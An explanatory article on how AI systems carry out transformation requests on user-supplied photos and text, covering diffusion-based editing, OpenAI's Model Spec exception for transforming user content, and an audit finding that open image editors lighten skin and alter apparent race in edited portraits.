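# When AI Turns Users' Photos and Words into Offensive or Deceptive Content

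## What a transformation request is and how AI systems carry it out

A transformation request asks an AI system to change, describe or restyle content that the user supplies, such as a photograph, a screenshot or a letter. In a request to create something new, such as "draw a lighthouse at dusk", the user supplies only an instruction. Chatbots, phone gallery apps and design programs accept transformation requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, but this figure does not separate edited photographs from pictures made from scratch.

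Some results of transformation requests have insulted the people shown, sexualised them, changed their apparent race or misled viewers about an event. Because the user supplied the material, it is harder than usual to tell where the harm began and who should be held responsible. Judging this requires some knowledge of what the systems do with the material.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, a study of how image editors treat unsafe pictures, write the whole exchange as

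$$R = S(I, T)$$

where $I$ is the source content, $T$ is the instruction and $R$ is whatever comes back. They have images in mind, but the notation works just as well when $I$ is a text. $S$ stands for the system, meaning the model together with any safety filters and interface code around it, so $R$ can be a refusal or an error message as well as a picture. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, write $M(i, p)$ instead, where $M$ is the editing model alone. The gap between $S$ and $M$ is real. Alibaba's hosted version of one Qwen editor blocked 6.8% of the requests that Yang and colleagues sent it, while the open model underneath, which they ran locally, blocked none.

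### The main kinds of request

| Kind | An everyday example | What the source leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing | Sharpen a blurred photo of a grandfather | The skin texture and eyelashes that the blur wiped out |
| Extending | Widen an upright photo to fit a landscape frame | Everything beyond the old edge |
| Editing | Take a stranger out of a beach picture | The sand and sea behind the stranger |
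| Restyling | Redraw a family snapshot as a cartoon | Which features to exaggerate |
| Captioning | Write a line for a photo of a retirement party | Who the people are and what they are doing |
| Meme-making | Put a joke over a picture of a sleeping colleague | The joke, and at whose expense it comes |
| Summarising | Cut a ten-page letter from the landlord to a paragraph | Which points matter |
| Translating | Put a neighbour's note into English | Words with no exact equivalent, such as a pronoun without gender |

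The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses finer divisions, sorting image edits alone into 21 tasks, from changing the weather to changing the number of apples on a table. It sorts by technique, so its "image repair" task covers both deblurring a photo and removing a watermark from one. Those are similar jobs for a model, but a photographer would likely object to the watermark's removal, so you can't tell much from the name of an operation about whether a given request is innocent.

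All eight kinds require something that the source content does not determine, as the right-hand column shows, so the system has to get it from somewhere else.

### Why an image editor redraws the picture

Older photo software computes new pixels from old ones by a fixed rule. To brighten a photo by a fifth, it changes a pixel value of 100 to 120, whether the pixel shows a cheek or a curtain. A generative image editor is an AI system that takes an image and a written instruction and produces a new picture that resembles the original. PhotoWorkout's *We Ran OpenAI's New Image Model on Real Photos* (2026) reports a test of GPT Image 2.5 on four photographs. When asked for a winter version of a mountain scene, the model kept the ridge lines, a wooden fence and the cabins in place. But the reviewer warns that fine textures and small text will differ from the source on a close look, because the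 model regenerates the entire frame.

Most AI image editors with a published design are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by learning to remove noise. They edit an image by encoding it, adding noise, removing noise, and decoding the result.

Encoding compresses the image: an encoder network turns it into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder network later turns a latent back into pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues used this method to save computation in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). The editor described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 16 and keeps 64 numbers for each cell of the grid. This reduces a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from about 3.1 million colour values to about 262,000 numbers.

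Rombach and colleagues wanted this step to discard only detail that nobody can see. It nearly does, but a photo that is encoded and decoded without any edit still changes slightly. On a standard set of test images, the Qwen Team report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 33.42 decibels for their encoder and decoder, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5 levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale for pixel values.

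The noise follows a formula that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made standard:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \varepsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture (or its latent), $\varepsilon$ is a set of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise builds up. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$ as the fraction of the original signal that remains, with noise replacing the rest.

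If $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.25$, the signal gets a weight of $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$ and the noise a weight of $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. (The squares of the weights add up to 1, not the weights themselves.) If one value in the picture is 0.6, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, and the random draw for it is −1.2, the noisy value is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.87 × 1.2, or about −0.74. A fairly bright spot has become a dark one, and its original brightness can't be recovered from that spot alone. Its neighbours help somewhat because noise averages out over a large area, so the outline of a head survives, but an eyelash or the lettering on a badge does not. This is not an extreme amount of noise, since in the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ drops to 0.25 after roughly 370 of the 1,000 steps.

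Denoising runs the other way. In training, the network receives noisy pictures and learns to estimate the noise in them. Given an estimate $\hat{\varepsilon}$, the formula rearranges into an estimate of the clean picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \hat{\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

At $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.25$, any error in the noise estimate is multiplied by 0.87/0.5, or about 1.7, in the estimated picture. At $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.01$, the factor is about 10. The noisier $x_t$ is, the less the result can depend on it and the more it depends on what the network learned from its training pictures. For this reason, the editor removes a little noise, makes a new estimate and repeats. The full Qwen-Image-2.0 model takes 40 such steps, and a faster version takes 4. The decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

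The simplest way to use this for editing is to add noise to the user's picture and then denoise it. Meng, He and colleagues (2021) did this in *SDEdit*, mostly to turn rough coloured sketches into realistic images. They found that starting 30 to 60% of the way to pure noise worked well for reasonable sketches. Adding more noise made the results more realistic but less like the sketch, and with pure noise the model produced a random realistic image unrelated to the sketch.

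Most current editors instead use a network that works on one sequence containing the instruction, the source picture and the picture in progress, as *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) describes. Only the picture in progress changes from step to step. *FineEdit* (2026) gives the mixing rule for training such a model on pairs of before and after pictures, $\hat{q} = t\varepsilon + (1 - t)q$, where $q$ is the latent of the *after* picture and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The *before* picture is supplied alongside this mixture without added noise. When a user requests an edit, there is no after picture yet, so the process starts from pure noise, at $t = 1$.

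This changes how much the model has to fill in. With the older method at $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.25$, half the signal survives. With the newer one, none does, and the model draws the whole output using the user's picture as a reference. In practice, the newer method is usually more faithful to the original, because the network can copy from a clean version of it at every step. But the network learned to copy during training, and it can copy some things better than others.

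However, a tool can restrict the edit to a marked region and keep the original everywhere else, an option Meng and colleagues described in 2021. Ideogram advertises its 4.6 model as making edits that leave the rest of the image untouched. Unless the product copies the original pixels back outside the edited area, "untouched" can only mean that a viewer notices no difference. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* uses more careful wording, stating that users can change a setting or a style while "retaining more of the details".

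### Keeping the source and obeying the instruction

An editor that reproduced the source perfectly would never change anything, and one that cared only for the instruction could return any picture that fitted it. Every editor has to settle somewhere between, and Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, made the choice unusually visible by giving it two dials. Their network estimates the noise three times at each step: once with no guidance, once with the source picture $c_I$, and once with both the picture and the instruction $c_T$. The editor then combines the estimates:

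$$\tilde{e} = e(\varnothing, \varnothing) + s_I\,[e(c_I, \varnothing) - e(\varnothing, \varnothing)] + s_T\,[e(c_I, c_T) - e(c_I, \varnothing)]$$

The weight $s_I$ multiplies the difference that the source picture makes to the estimate, and $s_T$ multiplies the further difference that the instruction makes. With both weights at 1, most of the terms cancel, leaving the network's ordinary estimate from the picture and instruction together. Brooks and colleagues typically got their best results with $s_I$ between 1 and 1.5 and $s_T$ between 5 and 10, so they exaggerated the instruction's effect much more than the picture's.

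They also measured the trade-off between keeping the output close to the input and making the change that the words described. Raising the score for one lowered the score for the other. No single setting suited every picture, so they tuned the weights by hand for each example. Even then, the model sometimes changed far more than the instruction called for or failed to isolate the object it named. The same photo and instruction also gave different edits when the starting noise differed, so $R = S(I, T)$ is a slight simplification. Two people who send identical requests can get different pictures, and perhaps only one of them will have cause to complain.

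In newer systems, the developer sets much of this balance during training instead of leaving it to adjustable settings. The Qwen Team train their editor with one reward for making the requested change and another for preserving the identity and structure of regions that should stay the same, and they adjust the weights of these rewards as training proceeds. The mix of training tasks also matters, because the Qwen model gets most of its practice creating images from text alone. That task makes up 90% of the mix at first and 70% later, with editing making up the rest.

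The instruction $T$ may also change before it reaches the image model. Qwen-Image-2.0 has a "prompt enhancer", a separate language model that rewrites what the user typed. For new pictures, it adds detail freely, inferring lighting, materials and layout from a short request. For edits, its training favours concise prompts that stay faithful to the user's wording.

### Which designs are in use

Zang and colleagues report that diffusion has dominated image editing since 2022, and that most earlier editors could handle only narrow domains such as faces or hair. *MSRAMIE* (2026) names two mainstream designs among current open models. In Qwen-Image-Edit, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) extracts the source picture's meaning, a compression encoder of the kind described above captures its appearance, and a diffusion transformer works from both. The FLUX Kontext and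 FLUX.2 models put text and pictures into a single sequence and use one network for both generating and editing.

The main alternative to diffusion is an autoregressive model, which turns the picture into a string of tokens and predicts them one after another, based on the source, the instruction and the tokens so far. It tends to follow complicated instructions well, but it is slower, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. Hybrids combine the two approaches. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to specify which approach it uses when it launched Images 2.0, so the answer is unknown outside the company. This matters little here, since both diffusion and autoregressive editors build a new picture unless something forces them to keep the old pixels.

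### How a model writes a caption

A captioning system runs on a vision-language model. The model cuts the picture into patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and passes these to a language model together with the instruction. The language model then writes the caption one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token:

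$$p(\text{caption} \mid I, T) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}, I, T)$$

Suppose a photo shows a woman in a white coat in a corridor, with a man beside her. The pixels show the coat but not whether she is a doctor, a pharmacist or a butcher, so the model picks one based on the words that went with similar pictures in its training data. Once it has written "doctor", it is more likely to call the man "her patient".

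Human captions encourage this, because people seldom describe only what is visible. Brooks and colleagues took their captions from LAION, a very large collection of images and captions from the web. One of them reads "Kate Hudson arriving at the Golden Globes 2015", although a photo of her in a dress does not show the year. A model trained on such pairs learns to supply names, places and occasions, and will do so for a stranger's photo as well. Models produce summaries and translations by the same word-by-word process, with a text in place of the picture, so there too they use patterns from the training data to fill in whatever the source leaves open.

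### The parties, and four places where harm can enter

A woman photographs a colleague asleep at his desk, asks a chatbot for a funny caption and posts the result to the office group. She is the user, and the colleague, whom nobody asked for permission, is the depicted person. The developer is the company that trained the model, and the platform is the company that offers it to her or publishes the output. The people who see the post are the audience.

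One company can be both developer and platform, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. With open models such as Qwen-Image-Edit or FLUX.2, the two can easily be different parties, since anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and build a service on it. The parties also know different things about a request. The user knows who the man is and what the joke is for. The platform has the photo and the request but seldom knows the context. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers sees neither the photo nor the request, and the audience sees only the post.

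When a result does harm, the harmful element can have entered at any of four points.

- *The input.* A user uploads an old street photo and asks for a sharper version. There is a slur on a wall in the background, too blurred to read. The editor does its job and now everyone can read it.
- *The instruction.* A pupil uploads an ordinary portrait of a classmate and asks the system to give her the body of a pig. The photo was harmless, and the model did as the pupil asked.
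- *The model.* A man asks for better light in his profile picture. He gets better light, and also paler skin and a narrower nose. This is an unrequested change, a difference between source and output that the instruction did not ask for, and it is no freak event: Seo and colleagues found lighter skin in 62–71% of the portraits that three open editors returned.
- *The use.* A user asks for a snowy version of the town square for a Christmas card. A stranger copies the picture and posts it in October as proof of a freak blizzard. The picture has not changed, only the claim that goes with it.

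One can find the source of the harm in a particular case by changing one element and keeping the others the same. If the same instruction produces nothing harmful from a different photo, the original photo is probably the source. Yang and colleagues built their test set this way, pairing each of 660 safe and unsafe images with the same nine instructions, so any difference in how a system treated the two groups had to come from the images.

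The method is limited when the harm comes from the input and the instruction together. For example, someone might upload a photo of a heavy man on a beach and ask for the words "Save the whales" across the top. Changing either the photo or the words would remove the insult.

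## The case for transforming whatever the user supplies

If the harmful element is already in the photo or text a user supplies, refusing to work on it doesn't remove it. If a model won't translate a threatening letter for a woman who can't read the language, she still has the letter but doesn't know what it threatens. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a transformation exception for such cases. It lets the models transform some user-supplied material that they would not create themselves. OpenAI has narrowed the exception a good deal since the first version.

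### How OpenAI narrowed the exception

In the first draft, the *Large Language Model Spec* (May 2024), OpenAI listed rules on lawbreaking, weapons, copyright, privacy and sexual content, then made an exception to all of them by saying that the assistant should "never refuse" to transform or analyse material that came from the user. Read literally, this covers someone who pastes in instructions for making nerve gas and asks for a cleaner copy. In a comment underneath, OpenAI softened the rule, accepting requests to translate, paraphrase, analyse, summarise or classify as long as the result did not add "significant, new information". The user also had to supply the content directly, rather than give only a web address or book title.

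The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec divided disallowed content into three classes: prohibited, restricted and sensitive. Mowshowitz explains in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that models could transform restricted and sensitive material but not prohibited material. The version OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October keeps the three classes.

| Class | Examples | May the model create it? | May the model transform it? |
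|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never | Never |
| Restricted | Steps for making weapons, private personal data | No, whatever the reason | Within limits |
| Sensitive | Erotica, gore, hateful material | Only in a fitting context, such as news or history | Within limits |

OpenAI's limits are tighter than in 2024. The assistant should now comply with "limited requests", such as translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar. The output should contain only material drawn from the user's input. The assistant should not fill in missing parts of disallowed content, refine dangerous details or correct instructions for doing harm, so it is no longer allowed to repair the nerve-gas recipe. There is no "good cause" exception, so it should also refuse a researcher who wants new disallowed material for a study.

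This wording probably lasted until the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists the main changes in the version of 18 August, and none of them concerns the exception, though it also mentions a few small changes without describing them. On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two texts and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, but with more emphasis in the new one on not exposing private personal information. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. Both changes might make a model more careful with a photo of somebody else. The wording examined below dates from October 2025 and may differ from the wording now in force.

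Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec, using 596 prompts that covered 225 of its clauses. An automated grader scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe report results for whole models and broad sections of the Spec, but not for the transformation exception. With fewer than three prompts per clause, a separate figure would have meant little. Their prompts were everyday text, without images or deliberate tricks, so the results can't show how the exception works for edited photographs.

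Other developers publish similar documents, but they have no common template. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists for writing them. The approaches differ deeply. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. A developer that relies on character has less need for a named exception, since it expects the model to recognize that a frightened person with a letter needs a translation. But outsiders will find it harder to predict which requests the model will refuse.

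### The argument from small added risk

OpenAI's main reason for the exception is that the added risk is minimal when the user already has the content. The full argument has five premises:

- The user already has the content.
- The output adds nothing new to it.
- Other tools can do the same job.
- Moderators, translators, researchers and other honest users need the service.
- The model can assume that the user holds the rights to the content.

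The first three are about risk, and a little algebra shows how they fit together. Let $p_0$ be the chance that the content does harm as it stands, $p_1$ the chance that the transformed version does harm, and $q$ the chance that a user whom the model refuses gets the same result elsewhere. If the model complies, the chance of harm is $p_1$. If it refuses, the chance is $q p_1 + (1 - q) p_0$. The difference between them is the risk that the model adds by complying:

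$$\text{added risk} = (1 - q)(p_1 - p_0)$$

If the user already has the content and the output adds nothing to it, $p_1$ should be close to $p_0$. If other tools can do the job, $q$ should be close to 1. Either condition alone would make the added risk small. The formula leaves out the needs of honest users because they are a benefit to weigh against the risk. It also leaves out the assumption about rights, which is a decision about who does the checking.

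### The user already has the content

A man has written "I know which school your daughter goes to" in English, and he wants it in Polish for a neighbour who reads no English. He already has the content, but it can't frighten the neighbour until somebody translates it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the English note has a 5% chance of doing harm and the Polish one 60%. If nine in ten people would get their translation elsewhere after the model refused, complying adds 0.1 × 0.55, or 5.5 percentage points, to the chance of harm. If only two in ten would, it adds 44 points. The availability of other translators is therefore the only thing that reduces the added risk here, since the man's possession of the note does not.

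However, the user is often the only person who sees the output. For example, someone may ask for a summary of an abusive email or want a hundred comments sorted into hateful and harmless. In these cases, $p_1$ is close to $p_0$ and could even be lower, because a summary spares the user from reading the abuse in full. The premise therefore holds if the output stays with the user, but not if it reaches someone who couldn't read or use the original, and the model often can't predict which will happen.

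OpenAI doesn't treat a user's possession of content as decisive. Its ban on sexual material involving children covers transformations, even though a user who uploads such material already has it. It is reasonable to see this as an exception for a uniquely serious harm, but such an exception means that the seriousness of the harm matters as well as who already has the content.

### The output adds nothing new

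Formatting can meet this condition almost exactly. OpenAI's 2024 draft gives the example of a developer who asks for type labels on code that contains a bug. The assistant should add the labels without fixing the bug. If it is talking to a person rather than sending its output to another program, it should also point out the bug.

A translation or summary can't be that exact, because the source leaves some choices open, but it can be close enough. A Polish insult may have several English equivalents, but the reader gets only one insult whichever the model picks. OpenAI wants to prevent new *disallowed* content, and a faithful translation adds none.

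The premise may not hold for generative image edits. OpenAI's exception for transforming user-supplied content seems to cover pictures, since OpenAI counts images and audio as content and applies its rule on gore to visual material. But the tasks it lists are all text tasks, and its two worked examples are translating a question about cannabis into German and turning an alumni directory into a table.

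On a strict reading, the output must consist only of material from the user's input. A generative edit always fails this test because the editor redraws the picture and invents the detail it lacks. On a looser reading, the edit only has to avoid adding disallowed content, and most edits pass. For example, redrawing a picnic photo as a watercolour adds brushstrokes that the user never supplied, but nothing disallowed.

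The looser reading is hard to defend for the pictures that need the exception. If a photo shows a wound or a naked body, software that regenerates the whole frame will create a new picture of a wound or a naked body, with details the camera never recorded. The premise holds for such a photo only if the software copies the disallowed part unchanged, for example by restricting the edit to a marked region elsewhere in the frame.

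### Other tools can do the same job

OpenAI makes a modest version of this claim, pointing out that many tools can encode, format, spell-check or translate "without advanced AI capabilities". The claim is hard to dispute for these tasks. A refusal would delay a determined harasser by about a minute, while a less resourceful user might go without a translation they badly needed.

But small obstacles do stop some people. Someone who types an angry request into a chatbot won't necessarily open a second program when the chatbot declines. So $q$ is below 1 even for translation, and probably much lower for anything that takes skill or special hardware.

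Developers could also easily stretch the premise too far. The open Qwen editor that Yang and colleagues ran on their own machines refused nothing, so a developer could say of almost any image edit that the user can get it elsewhere. If every developer reasoned this way, each could justify complying by pointing to the others. OpenAI avoids this circular reasoning by comparing its models only with simple tools. But then the premise doesn't support most generative edits, because a spell-checker or a brightness slider can't widen a photo or redraw a face as a cartoon.

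### Honest users need the service

OpenAI mentions content moderation and annotation (labelling material, for instance to train a filter). Moderators can't decide whether to remove a post if they can't get the slur in it translated. Companies could give moderators and researchers a separate service and refuse everyone else, but that would exclude many people who need help and have no professional credentials, such as a tenant with an abusive letter from the landlord, or a father who has found messages in another language on his son's phone.

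The refusal to allow "good cause" exceptions fits this premise because moderators have to deal with existing hateful posts and seldom need new ones. The exception for user-supplied material therefore serves most of their work without letting the model write hate speech on request. It doesn't help some researchers, such as those who want new examples to test a filter.

Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends partly on how many requests come from people like the tenant and how many from people like the landlord, and OpenAI gives no estimate when it states the rule. Even so, the benefits of translation probably outweigh the risks, because it helps a threatened person a great deal and the harasser has other tools.

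### The model can assume that the user holds the rights

OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users have the rights and permissions to provide their content, because its terms of use forbid violating other people's rights. In the alumni example, the user wants names, class years and phone numbers from the directory. The people listed presumably gave their numbers to a school, and no one has asked them about this use. OpenAI still treats a refusal as a violation of the Spec.

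The terms of use are weak evidence of what users do, because users may not follow them. OpenAI's better defence is that the model seldom has enough context to judge who holds the rights, so the company handles misuse outside the model. In 2024, it mentioned monitoring for unusual activity and responding to reports of unauthorised content. By October 2025, it had added blocking specific requests.

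This arrangement is workable for a user's own letter or a company's own spreadsheet. But the right to upload a photo of somebody else doesn't establish that the person shown has agreed to have it altered, even if the user took the photo and owns it. Reports help only after the photo has been altered, and only if that person finds out.

### Five requests put to the test

The argument works as intended when a user asks for a translation of a threat she has received. The woman already has the letter, the translation goes back to her, and she may need it for the police. If the letter contains slurs, these are sensitive content and the exception covers them. A faithful translation also serves her better than a cautious one, because if the model softened "we will burn your house" to "we are angry about your house", she might not call anyone.

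*Translating a threat one means to send.* The letter and the instruction could be identical to those in the previous case. If the user announces the plan, the assistant should refuse, because the exception does not override OpenAI's separate rule against facilitating illicit behaviour. If the user explains nothing and the purpose is unclear, the assistant should assume good intentions, and OpenAI forbids it to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Similarly, under the Spec, the assistant should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, but not for someone who wants to know how much explosive to buy.

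A sender can therefore get a threat translated by not mentioning their purpose. The choice of language is weak evidence of who is asking. A victim usually wants the threat put into their own language and a sender wants it put into someone else's, but a victim may also need a version for a foreign court. OpenAI's rule lets some senders through so that the assistant doesn't have to interrogate victims. That seems the right choice, since any free translation program can do the same job.

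A user pastes in a post that calls the members of a religion vermin and asks the assistant to correct the grammar. The exception appears to allow this, since OpenAI lists grammar among the permitted tasks and places its rule on hateful material in the sensitive class. The ban on correcting harmful instructions doesn't apply because the post contains no instructions. But the user probably wants to publish the corrected post, which would give it to people who don't already have it.

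The result fits poorly with another of OpenAI's examples. A user who wants new ideas for taunting a gay classmate should get a refusal, but one who wrote the taunts himself and asked only for better grammar could arguably get help. Fixing commas and spelling is defensible, because a word processor does as much. But a language model can also clarify a clumsy sentence and make the insult more hurtful, which improves the hateful content even if the model adds no new accusation. The permission to improve grammar doesn't clearly distinguish correcting errors from strengthening the insult.

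A human-rights worker has a dark photo of bodies in a street and wants to brighten it to see it better. Software can do this by tripling every pixel value, which turns 12 into 36 and leaves 0 at 0, so it adds nothing the camera missed. The worker already has the photo, and any phone can brighten it. An assistant that can run code could do the same arithmetic.

If the assistant sends the photo to a generative editor, the editor may fill the black areas with plausible contents, such as a face or a gun beside a hand. OpenAI's rule against inferring missing parts of disallowed content should exclude this. Whether the request is acceptable therefore depends on which software carries it out, and the worker may not know which was used. The assistant should use the arithmetic rather than the editor.

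A user uploads a snapshot of a stranger on a train and asks for a cartoon of her. Ordinary snapshots and cartoons are neither restricted nor sensitive, so the model needs no special exception to comply. The argument for the exception also gives the request little support. The user doesn't already have the cartoon, making it requires choosing which of the woman's features to exaggerate, and the right to upload her picture doesn't mean she has agreed to the joke.

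None of this makes the cartoon harmful, and most such pictures probably bother no one. But anyone defending it would have to cite something other than the photo's origin, such as the mildness of the drawing or the user's plan to keep it private. If the user instead asks for an image of her undressed, the fact that the user supplied the photo is no defense. OpenAI is considering whether to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings, but it rules out sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people.

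## Changes nobody asked for

Image editors often make changes the user didn't ask for, even when the request is innocent. This weakens the case for transforming users' material, which rests partly on the premise that the output adds nothing new. In Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking* (2026), the journalist Mischa Anouk Smith describes how her boyfriend uploaded a photo of her to an AI service and asked it to add a dalmatian. The service added the dalmatian, but it also gave Smith a beaming smile with straight white teeth, higher cheekbones, smoother skin and tidier eyebrows.

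### Unrequested changes and failed edits

A generative editor redraws the whole frame, so everything it returns differs from the original in ways the instruction did not ask for. It makes sense to count as unrequested changes only the differences that someone comparing the two pictures could notice, and to leave out any that the instruction requires in practice. For example, a dog on a lead needs a hand to hold the lead, and a snowy street needs snow on the parked cars. A noticeable change counts if the editor could have carried out the instruction just as well without it. The change to Smith's teeth counts because the editor could have added the dalmatian without altering them.

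If her boyfriend had got the same photo back with no dog, the edit would have failed. A dog with five legs would have been the requested change done badly. Let $N$ be the set of differences that the instruction requires and $D$ the set of noticeable differences in the output. A failed edit leaves out part of $N$. The unrequested changes are $D \setminus N$, the noticeable differences that the instruction didn't require. A test that checks only whether the editor followed the instruction covers $N$ but not $D \setminus N$, so it would give Smith's picture full marks.

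People also notice some of these faults more easily than others. Nobody overlooks a missing dog, but Smith's boyfriend did overlook her new face.

Vague instructions make $N$ hard to determine. "Make this look professional" may call for a plain background, better light and perhaps a jacket, but nobody needs paler skin to look professional. Some edits follow no instruction at all. Foley (2026), in *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images are freaking people*, reports complaints from users that platforms generated or edited photos without their consent. In these cases the whole edit is unrequested, and users object to it being made at all, however faithful the result.

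### An audit of 5,040 edited portraits

Seo and colleagues found that three open image editors lightened skin in 62–71% of portraits. They designed their audit to measure failed edits and unrequested changes separately. From FairFace, a public collection of face photos labeled by race, gender and age, they chose one portrait for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands, 84 in total. They then ran each portrait with each of 20 instructions through FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, producing 5,040 outputs.

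Ten of the instructions give the person an occupation, such as senior executive, medical specialist or cleaner. The other ten suggest a vulnerability, such as using a wheelchair, needing medical care or growing old. None of the 20 mentions race, skin tone or gender, so any change to those was unrequested.

Seo and colleagues define two types of failure, using scores from 1 to 5. *Soft Erasure* occurs when the editor returns a picture but the requested change scores 2 or less. For example, when asked to show an Indian woman in her fifties as a wheelchair user, one editor returned nearly the same portrait with slightly different light. *Stereotype Replacement* is an unrequested change in the person's apparent race or gender that scores 3 or more. In one example, an editor convincingly turned a Black woman in her thirties into a chief executive, but it also changed her skin from deep brown to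 medium tan and altered her hair texture. The name is slightly misleading because a change counts whether or not the new face fits a stereotype.

Step1X-Edit changed people's apparent race least often, but it also had the most failed edits, at 21.6%, compared with 6.2% for FLUX.2-dev and 3.0% for Qwen-Image-Edit. An editor that often fails to make the requested edit has fewer chances to change something else, so a low rate of unrequested changes isn't enough to recommend it.

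The editors lightened 72–75% of outputs from Indian and Black portraits, 54% from East Asian portraits and 44% from White ones. The 44% figure for White portraits suggests that some of the effect is general brightening, perhaps because the editors associate executives and fashion models with studio lighting. Pale skin also has less room to get lighter, which might widen the gap between groups.

These explanations work less well for changes in apparent race. Seo and colleagues found such changes in 14% of outputs from Indian portraits and 1% of those from White portraits. Their results for each editor show that the Indian portraits were not a special case.

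| Source portrait | Average of the three | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 13.8% | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Latino | 13.7% | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Black | 12.8% | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 11.6% | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| East Asian | 5.6% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| White | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

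Averaged over the three editors, the rates for Latino, Middle Eastern and Black portraits are within about a point of the rate for Indian portraits. Which group fares worst depends on the editor, but White portraits fare best with all three. Each row is based on only 12 source photographs, so one unusual portrait could change a figure noticeably. Seo and colleagues therefore present the rates as a diagnosis of these editors under controlled conditions, not as an estimate of what happens to users in general.

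### How the judges scored the faces

Two AI models, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, compared each output with its source and scored the success of the edit and the changes in skin tone, race, gender and age. On the skin scale, 3 means no change, 4 slightly lighter and 5 much lighter. When the two scores $g$ and $o$ were at most one point apart, Seo and colleagues combined them like this:

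$$\hat{s} = \left\lfloor \frac{g + o}{2} + 0.5 \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, so a result halfway between two scores always goes to the higher one. If one judge gives 3 and the other 4, the portrait counts as lighter. If they give 3 and 2 (slightly darker), it counts as unchanged.

This inflates the lightening figure. Suppose an editor changed nobody's skin, and each judge independently gave a correct 3 in 80% of cases, a mistaken 2 in 10% and a mistaken 4 in 10%. Under the formula, 17% of the portraits would then count as lighter and only 1% as darker. The real judges' error rates may be different, but some of the 62–71% is probably due to rounding. The judges' instructions also stated the race of the person in the source, which might have primed them to look for racial changes.

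To check the AI judges' scores, Seo and colleagues recruited 30 people online and had three of them rate each of 500 outputs. People gave each editor an average skin score of about 3.2, while the AI judges gave 3.5 to 3.6 on the same pictures. A score of 3 means no change, so people saw roughly a third as much lightening as the AI judges did. But people's scores also differed significantly between racial groups, in the same direction as the AI judges' scores, so the disparity is better supported than the headline percentage.

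People also rated the edits as less successful than the AI judges did. Step1X-Edit averaged 2.97 for success from people and 3.90 from the AI judges, so the audit probably undercounts failed edits.

A side experiment on gender is much weaker evidence of unrequested changes than it first appears. Seo and colleagues gave two of the editors 50 sentences about occupations, each with a photo of a man and a photo of a woman, and 84–86% of outputs shifted towards the gender stereotype for the job. However, most of the sentences contain a pronoun that matches the stereotype, so an editor can produce the stereotyped image just by following the instruction. In one, a chief thanks a nurse "because she gave excellent care", which identifies the nurse as a woman.

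### Describing the face to protect it

Seo and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no change to the editor. An AI model describes seven visible features of the source portrait: skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and anything distinctive, such as glasses or a birthmark. This description is added before the user's instruction. For one Black woman, it began with an instruction to keep her "deep brown skin with warm undertones", followed by her round face, broad nose and braided hair. The descriptions avoid racial labels because a label could introduce the associations they are meant to keep out.

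Race-change scores for FLUX.2-dev, the editor with the most drift, fell by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian, 1.08 for Latino, 0.56 for East Asian and 0.06 for White portraits.

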